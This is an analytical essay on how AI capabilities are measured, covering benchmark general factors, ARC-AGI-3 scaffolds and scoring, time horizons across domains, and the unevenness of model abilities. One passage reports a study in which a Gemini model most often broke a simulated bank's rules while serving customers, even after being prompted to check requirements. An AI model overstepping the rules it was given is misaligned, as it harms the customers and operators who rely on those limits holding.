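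Picture tests might weaken the general factor considerably. Across the ten models Haznitrama and colleagues studied, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated (0.09) with the average on standard benchmarks. On the eight safety benchmarks, researchers needed three factors to account for 77% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results, such as an earlier team finding three factors where Ilić and Gignac found one, partly to collections of tests that are too narrow.

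### What a second factor adds

A second component shows how models' profiles differ. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores, and the second is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on the second component do well at tasks such as office work and operating a computer, but relatively badly at two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

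Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those predicted from a single capability number. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The two analyses draw on much of the same data, so they are not independent confirmation. But the pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic produced it on purpose.

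Specialisation can be important even when the second component is small. Suppose a model's z-scores on coding and vision are g + s and g − s, where s is its lean towards coding. If g has a standard deviation of 3 across the models and s has one of 1, the second component accounts for 10% of the variation. In a sample of models from the same month, the standard deviation of g might be only 1, and the share would rise to 50%. Each model's J equals the size of its s in both cases, so only the share depends on which other models are in the sample.

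To test whether extra factors were useful, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain disappeared with decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well. Hardy and colleagues also found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted models' answers better than a general factor alone. One general factor therefore explains most of the differences between models, but some of the remaining differences are real.

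It is harder to show that getting better at one thing makes models worse at another. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, found that seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, and took this as evidence of trade-offs. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. Its weights on the five benchmarks were nearly equal, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a positive leftover on one benchmark requires a negative one elsewhere. If the leftovers vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

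Competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, however, as were school arithmetic and programming. But the result is based on only 19 models, and the correlation between mathematics and science nearly disappeared from one period to the next.

### Intelligence as one quantity in arguments about risk

Some arguments about the dangers of AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises past the human level, after which AI outperforms people at everything, including persuasion and hacking. The general factor supports part of this view, because a model with much better overall scores than its predecessors will probably also be better at related tasks that nobody has tested yet. This is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities whenever overall scores jump, even if the developer did not train the model for them.

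Correlations between test scores do not show that a single underlying ability causes them. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which summarises the correlations, from a psychological g, which would explain them. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how a statistical g could exist without a psychological one. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share 25 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. This is roughly the correlation found between people's test scores.

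Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since its strength in programming did not come with exceptional strength in advanced mathematics.

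The difference matters for forecasts because, in a deep world, a company could create a dangerous ability by accident while working on something harmless. In a contingent world, progress would remain broad only while developers kept funding it, and an ability nobody worked on could lag for years. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Training a model on one ability and measuring the others would be more direct, because it tests cause and effect.

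Safety does not reduce to one quantity either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, how strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated (0.01) to a factor that combined two tests, one of truthfulness and one made up of questions that models should not answer.

Even with a perfect general factor, AI would not reach human level on every test at once. In the example with three models, a model beats the average person on the second test once g rises above −2, but on the first only once g rises above 2. An attack that needed only the second ability would therefore become possible long before one that needed both. By the time a model matched the average person on the first test, it would be four standard deviations ahead on the second.

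## A worked case: ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games with no instructions. ARC Prize reported a human score of 100%, while every leading AI model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Part of that rise came from better models and part from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test.

### The games and the scoring

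Each of the 135 games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses a key or clicks on a cell, sees what happens, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels require several ghosts to hold switches open at the right moments. ARC Prize published 25 of the games, uses 55 semi-private ones to test models for its leaderboard, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

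The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 100 scored (10/100)², or 1%, and a model that needed 20 scored 25%. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

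Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%.

### What "humans score 100%" meant

ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on members of the public, and a game could enter the test only if at least two people completed all its levels. As with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, this rule guaranteed the 100% human score, so the score did not mean that a typical person could finish every game.

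In April 2026, ARC Prize released data from its study of 458 people, including 342 recorded attempts at the public games. Of these attempts, 145 (42%) were completed. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same recordings that the average tester scored 48%. Even that may be slightly too high, because the organisers excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort.

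With the data, ARC Prize announced two changes to the scoring:

- The baseline for each level became the median player instead of the second-best. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, so a very fast run could reflect luck as much as reasoning.
- The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still ended up below 100%.

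ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point. It was larger for at least one higher-scoring system. Fox and colleagues report that a run by the scaffold Arcgentica rises from 36.1% to 39.0% when rescored under newer rules. Claude Opus 4.6's published launch score also rose, from 0.25% to 0.50%, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline cannot lower a score, so something besides the scoring must have changed between the two sets of results.

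The new baseline is still higher than the typical tester's performance, because the median for each level includes only the people who completed it.

### Hand-built scaffolds on the public games

The official test originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Other developers built scaffolds that let models write code, keep notes or simulate the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games.

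*ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers' paper, gives two reasons for excluding such scaffolds from the official scores. One is that they can contain human insight into the games. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

The other reason is that scaffolds transferred poorly to new games. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built scaffolds around three games, and the organisers then tried them on the rest of the public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. tr87 was not one of the three games, although The Decoder describes it as one the scaffold's builders knew. So the scaffold transferred to one new game and failed on another, which is also among the hardest for people. The tr87 score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough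 to play.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), in which models wrote and revised their own scaffolds, provides better evidence of poor transfer. Only five of the 18 final versions that were cheaper to run gained more than five points on games not used during development.

But a scaffold can help without containing solutions. Fox and colleagues, from the Duke team, gave coding agents a complete, searchable record of everything that had happened in the game. This raised GPT-5.5's average on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. With the same record, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%.

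Differences between scaffolds can also matter less than differences between models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding scaffold. With the same model and reasoning effort, the best and worst versions scored 5 to 14 points apart. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the simplest version, at the higher of two effort settings, raised the score from 40.7% to 72.5%. But GPT-5.5 came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included material about them.

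Scores on the public games should not be compared directly with official scores, which come from the harder semi-private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's 99.95% on the 25 public games with its official 30.16%. That difference comes partly from the scaffold and partly from the games.

### What the standard scaffold forgot

The official test had its own scaffold, which greatly affected the results. It kept the model's visible replies but discarded the private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest turns once the record passed 175,000 characters. A model therefore had to work out much of the game again on each turn, unless it had written its conclusions into its replies.

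OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises old turns instead of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted settings of this kind. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less even, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard scaffold and a "Provider Adapter", which uses each company's own way of preserving reasoning and summarising old turns.

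Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tried to find out which part of the change matters. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed one component at a time:

| Private reasoning | Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | Dropped | Yes | 9.2 |
| Discarded | Summarised | Yes | 63.1 |
| Discarded | Summarised | No | 36.3 |
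| Kept | Summarised | No | 71.8 |

The first row is close to the standard scaffold and the last is the Provider Adapter. Summarising old turns recovered most of the difference by itself, as long as the prompt included an invitation to take notes. These numbers are rough because each average counts only one run per game, and two runs of the standard scaffold on the same game scored 18 and 58. Lencevicius also chose games where the Adapter was already known to help.

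A separate experiment shows why forgetting is so harmful here. Lencevicius gave a small OpenAI model tasks that required a fact from much earlier. After the scaffold had dropped the fact, the model succeeded in all 200 tasks if it could look the fact up again, but in 15, no better than guessing, if it could not. ARC-AGI-3 does not display the rules that a model works out for itself, so they are lost unless the model or the scaffold saves them.

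People and AI received the same games and instructions, but their information was not identical, despite ARC Prize's emphasis that it was, because people also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Provider Adapter therefore gives a fairer comparison of how well people and models learn the games. The standard scaffold also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, a useful skill that people did not have to depend on.

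### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
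| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At any one setting, the choice of scaffold changes the score by 36 to 81 points. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Strangely, Astra did better on the standard scaffold with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard scaffold keeps, but ARC Prize did not test this.

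With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Since that median leaves out people who never finished the level, Astra's lead over the average tester is larger. But people earned a bonus for finishing games, not for saving actions, so they might have been more efficient with a different incentive. Models were not told how they would be scored either.

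The choice of human figure changes how these scores look in a capability profile. Suppose that people's scores have a standard deviation of 35 points and that OpenAI's estimate of 48% also holds for the semi-private games:

| Result | z-score if people average 100% | z-score if people average 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at launch, 0.5% | −2.84 | −1.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold, 62.7% | −1.07 | 0.42 |
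| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Treating 100% as the human average roughly doubles the gap at launch and makes Astra on the standard scaffold look worse than people, when it was probably already better than the average tester. The semi-private games are harder for people too, so the true human average on them may be below 48%, which would raise all three z-scores in the last column.

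The best models' Adapter scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. Scores on the standard scaffold still differ widely. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 65.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, although these come from different effort settings.

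### Separating scoring, scaffolds and models

Scoring explains very little of the rise. The new baseline and limit added a few points at most in the published comparisons. Squaring made low scores lower, but official runs stop once a model has used five times the median number of actions, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%, under the current rules. If Opus 4.6's 0.5% came from runs with this cutoff, it would have been at most 2.5% without the squaring and at most 12.5% if every completed level had earned full credit, so the model was failing most of the levels.

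The scaffold and the model both made a large difference, as the scores of two OpenAI models released about two months apart show:

| Model and games | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games, and changing Astra's scaffold added another 37.2. Calculated this way, the better model accounts for 60% of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%. Counting the scaffold change first requires using the public games, where it added 25.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra would also score 99.9% on those games, the better model added the remaining 61.6 points, or 71% of the rise. The better model therefore contributed roughly 60% to 70% of the improvement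 between these two releases, and the scaffold contributed the rest. The shares depend on the order because the two changes interact, and the second calculation also mixes results from two sets of games.

Even the standard scaffold may have changed. In the April prompt, models were told only that their whole reply would be carried to the next turn. By late September, the prompt included an invitation to add any context that should be carried forward. In Lencevicius's tests, removing that invitation from a different scaffold lowered the score by 27 points. If GPT-5.6 Sol played with the older prompt, some of the 54.9 points are due to the difference in wording.

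The gains from better models may also come partly from training on similar games. ARC Prize had released three preview games in the summer of 2025, so developers had time to do this. The semi-private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits how much such practice would help, but one can't tell from the scores whether models improved through practice or became better at learning in general.

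For the models that scored below 1% at launch, the split cannot be made. ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026 show no rerun of those models with the Provider Adapter, and still list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%. The closest evidence comes from runs with coding scaffolds on the public games, where Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% and GPT-5.4 between 31% and 54%. Both models predate the full public release, so they probably had not memorised most of the games. Their official scores had therefore hidden a real ability to learn unfamiliar games. But the scaffolds gave them programming tools, which people did not have, and the public games were easier than those in the official test. Only a run of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the semi-private games, with the model's reasoning preserved and no other help, would show how much of the original gap came from forgetting.

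## How uneven models look once the measurements are corrected

On ARC-AGI-3, one large gap nearly disappeared after both the scaffold and the models changed. Testing whether a whole capability profile is uneven is harder, because the tester has to control several errors across many domains at once. Researchers have tried to do this by rating what each question demands, and by measuring tasks in different fields by how long they take people.

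### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a score depends on the mix of questions. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every question on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

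GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on levels, which correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.86 on average.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the researchers use only questions whose other demands are all at level 3 or below, so a failure is less likely to come from missing knowledge.

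Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in both logic and social reasoning, and that its success rate at demand level d is σ(4 − d), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. It succeeds on 88% of level-2 questions, 73% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 27% at level 5. It would score 38% on a logic test split equally between levels 4 and 5, and 81% on a social reasoning test split equally between levels 2 and 3. The raw scores differ by 42 points (before rounding) even though the two abilities are equal, because the logic questions are harder.

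Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

The method also records three things that distort scores. A common question is more likely to have leaked into the training data. Ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, although they need no more mathematical skill. A multiple-choice question can be answered by luck, so a nineteenth measure records how hard each answer is to guess.

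Even after this correction, the 15 models tested were uneven, and their strengths and weaknesses differed. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and social reasoning, although the social reasoning result is based on only about 300 questions.

The profiles also predict results. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to forecast from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. When given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for kinds of task the program had not seen and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but that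 figure appears to be the same pairwise measure, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o, rather than the share of forecasts that were right.

This is good evidence that the profiles are more than artifacts of particular tests. But the profiles can't give a value for J, because the scales contain no human average or standard deviation. People may find a level-4 logic question much harder than a level-4 social one. A tester could fix this by giving a sample of the questions to people and calculating their profile the same way. The study's most accurate model was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and all the questions were text, so the results don't cover pictures, long projects or current models.

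### Time horizons outside software

METR's time horizons do include a human comparison, since they measure a task by how long skilled people take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. To allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions, it added a chance level c to the formula:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

As before, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With four answer choices, c is 25%, so a model at its horizon scores 62.5% rather than 50%.

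| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

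Time horizons aren't useful for video questions because longer videos were not much harder for the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

Time horizons therefore differed far more across domains than rates of progress did. A 40-fold to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the lag stays at two years and the ratio between their horizons stays the same. Self-driving was falling further behind because its horizon doubled only 0.6 times a year, compared with about three times for software. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow more than fivefold each year.

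Errors in the human times are too small to explain the difference between the software and computer-use horizons. In a reanalysis of METR's software tasks, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if such errors had raised the software horizon and lowered the computer-use horizon, the remaining difference would be at least 40 / 2.3², or about 7.6-fold.

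The slope of the curve, β, is a bigger worry. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6. If a model scores 88% on tasks that take people 30 minutes, its horizon is five hours with a β of 0.6 but only about 95 minutes with a β of 1.2. The wrong slope also distorts the measured rate of progress, because it stretches or compresses every gain.

Part of the computer-use gap may also come from one narrow weakness. The OSWorld paper, which introduced the screen-based test, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If an agent succeeds at 40% of tasks and inaccurate clicks are the only cause of three-quarters of its failures, precise clicking would raise its score to 85% and, with a β of 0.6, lengthen its horizon about twelvefold. But the horizon was also short on WebArena, where agents could read the page as text, so clicking is probably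 not the whole explanation.

Newer figures show faster progress in software. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days on an enlarged set of tasks, compared with 165 days on the old set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. For the comparison between domains, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), published the same month, still cites the 2025 ratio of 40 to 100.

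Comparisons between domains are fair only if the model uses the same reasoning effort in each. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning and estimated that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. A working week is 60 to 160 times as long. This ratio is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that letting a model write out its reasoning can matter as much as the choice of domain.

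### Research mathematics and freelance work

The starkest recent contrast is between mathematics and paid freelance projects. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The index is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported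 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

These results seem to show a gap of 56 points, but they differ in several other ways:

- **The models.** The mathematics score belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 21% on the freelance projects in Anthropic's table. The gap within that one model is therefore about 77 points.
- **The effort.** Fable 5.2 worked at high effort. A developer usually knows how to get the best from its own model, so 21% may be a lower bound for Astra.
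- **The people.** The freelance index compares each result with work by someone who specialises in that kind of project. The 97.6% involves no human comparison at all.
- **The tasks.** FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check. The freelance projects often require drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, so a low score may partly reflect poor vision or unfamiliar software.
- **The scoring.** A freelance project with one bad component can fail. If a typical project had ten independent parts, an agent that got each one right 91.5% of the time would pass only about 41%.

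The mismatch in human standards is especially misleading. The freelancer's own work counts as the standard, so the human score looks like 100%, but a second freelancer would not reach that. If two people are equally good and judges call their work equal in a share q of cases, the second person's work will be at least as good as the first's with probability

(1 + q) / 2

If q is 20%, a freelancer as good as those who produced the reference work would score 60%. Fable 5.2 would then be 19 points behind that freelancer, rather than 59. A typical freelancer might score lower, because the reference work came from people who had completed the job successfully.

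A fair standard in mathematics would be one professional attempting every problem, whatever its field, in a limited time. Few mathematicians would come close to 97.6% on research-level problems outside their specialities. Comparing both scores with individual professionals therefore makes the freelance gap smaller, but probably leaves the model far ahead in mathematics. The contrast is real, but calculating its size in standard deviations would require human scores on both tests.

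It is harder to say whether the contrast has grown. The 2025 scores of 5% and 2.5% were so near zero that they could have hidden a large difference in ability. On Epoch AI's S-shaped scale, a rise from 5% to 97.6% covers 6.6 units and a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% covers 3.3, so mathematics appears to have improved twice as much. But this assumes that both tests have the same slope, and the first figure is only approximate.

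Differences between leading models are small compared with this contrast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when the general index began, the six-point gap between Astra's scores corresponds to a factor of about 2.3, compared with a factor of 40 to 100 between software and computer use. The two comparisons use different domains, but they fit the earlier finding that models can share large gaps that testers miss when they compare the models only with one another.

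### From test profiles to finished work

A profile of basic abilities also leaves out much of what a model does as an agent. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from eight families simulated bank customer-service tasks. They collected seven scores for each model from standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. They also used records of each model's work on the bank tasks to score seven operations, including choosing the next action, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time.

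To test whether the first profile predicts the second, they left out one model family at a time, fitted a formula to the others, and applied it to the missing family. The basic profile explained about 37% of the variation in the overall operation score. Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower, although it had some of the highest scores for knowledge and for judging its own confidence.

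Gemini's shortfall does not appear to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues restarted three models from the same points in earlier conversations, and Gemini broke the bank's rules most often. The difference remained even with a prompt to check the requirements before acting. This makes a real weakness more likely, though a better scaffold might still help.

The researchers also tried to predict each model's final task score:

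| Information used | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 8.5 |
| Basic test profile | 6.9 |
| Operation scores | 4.8 |
| Both | 4.6 |

Operation scores have an advantage here because they come from the same conversations as the task scores, and the study covers only one kind of work. Still, it shows why a tester who wants to know how a model performs on jobs should not build the whole profile from short questions.

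All 15 models scored between 63 and 81 for understanding the customer's goal, but only 30 to 50 for deciding whether to continue, stop or hand the customer over. Without people's scores on the same operations, we can't tell whether the models share a weakness in making this decision or were held to a harder standard on it.

Other testers also find weaknesses in work that depends on judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update contained similar tasks. METR staff considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

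The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. People's ideas for new evaluations are often useless too. A fair test would mix proposals from people and models and have judges assess them without knowing who wrote each one.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the idea of a jagged frontier in 2023, describes gaps in AI's taste and judgement. These are the observations of one user, who did not use a fixed set of tasks or count successes and failures. They agree with the results from Epoch AI and METR but add little independent evidence about how common such failures are.

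### Why some gaps remain

One explanation is that a model is much easier to train when a computer can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for the good ones. A program can test a piece of code or compare a mathematical answer with the right one millions of times. Nobody can do that for a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear.

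Automatic checking could explain the lead in mathematics and software, but it doesn't explain why agents still lagged far behind in 2025 on computer-use tests, which can also check automatically whether an agent has changed the right file or setting. Automatic checking helps only if the model can perceive the task and try it without much time or compute.

Work that is hard to reward in training is usually also hard to grade in a test. METR found that agents score substantially lower when reviewers judge the whole result than they do on automatic checks. Software that passes every test may still be badly documented or hard to maintain. Automatic scores can therefore exaggerate a peak in programming, and judges with different standards can exaggerate a gap elsewhere. To separate these errors from real unevenness, testers should have people grade a sample of work in every domain by the same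 standard.

Missing context is another explanation for uneven performance. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of their policy research centre at Georgetown University. The job requires using several awkward computer systems, recognising which guidance is out of date and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, so the colleague can't paste it into a model's prompt as a programmer can paste code.

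If a tester compares a model that has only a short brief with an employee of ten years, part of the gap comes from missing information, which a new employee would lack too. METR compares its time horizons with what a new hire or freelancer could do, rather than with what someone who knows the project could do. To check whether the model also has a weakness of its own, the tester can give it and a capable newcomer the same documents and the same chance to ask questions. If the newcomer improves much more, the model has a real weakness in learning the job.

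Physical work has further obstacles. A robot cannot practise as cheaply or as quickly as a program that writes code, and its mistakes may break something. Better scaffolds or more tokens will not supply the hardware a model needs for physical work, so the large gap suggested by METR's coffee-making estimate is less likely to be a measurement artifact than a gap on a text test.

### Will the gaps close?

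Toner argues that unevenness will probably last. Besides how easily a task can be checked, how much context it needs and whether it is physical, she points to whether someone is trying to make the system fail. Military users face such opponents, as does a company whose AI agent reads messages from strangers, but a scientist using AI does not. A model may therefore be reliable in one setting and unsafe in another, even if the task is otherwise the same.

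Her argument is compatible with fast progress. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but expects these abilities to arrive at different times, which would matter for workplaces and safety. She also doubts that a job is purely mental just because someone can do it by video call. An experienced laboratory scientist can advise a colleague remotely, but that advice draws on decades of building and repairing equipment.

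In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

The evidence that a chasm exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. METR and Epoch AI both found weak judgement in models that excel at checkable work. But the best score on the freelance projects, which are also open-ended, rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. The chasm could still be growing if checkable abilities improved even faster. Showing that would take repeated tests of both checkable and open-ended work, with room for scores to rise on each and the same human standard throughout.

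The best argument that gaps are closing starts with the many that have already shrunk. Some of Toner's own examples involve older models that could not count how often two lines crossed or click the right button in an online shop. Since then, the best models have become much better at reading clocks and learning unfamiliar games. In METR's comparison, models were improving at computer use about as fast as at software tasks, and developers have strong commercial reasons to work on whatever customers complain about. They could also train models on open-ended work with people or other models as graders.

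Progress in AI research might speed this up. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of about two. Models that can do AI research could help find ways to train the abilities they lack. But models are weak at judgement tasks such as choosing a research direction and designing a useful evaluation, so people may have to do that work for some time. Faster research on checkable problems could widen the gap at first.

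The two sides may also mean different things when they say the gap is closing. Suppose a model's horizon is 40 hours in software and 48 minutes in another domain, and both double every 3.6 months. After a year, the second horizon is about eight hours, a full working day, and users may feel that the gap has closed even though the software horizon is still 50 times as long.

J has a similar problem, because clipping brings it to 0 once a model is at least three standard deviations ahead of people on every task, even if its lead is much larger on some tasks than on others. If someone forecasts that jaggedness will disappear, models may stop falling below people on any task and still perform unevenly. Forecasters should therefore say whether they expect models to reach a given human standard on every task or expect the differences in performance between tasks to shrink.
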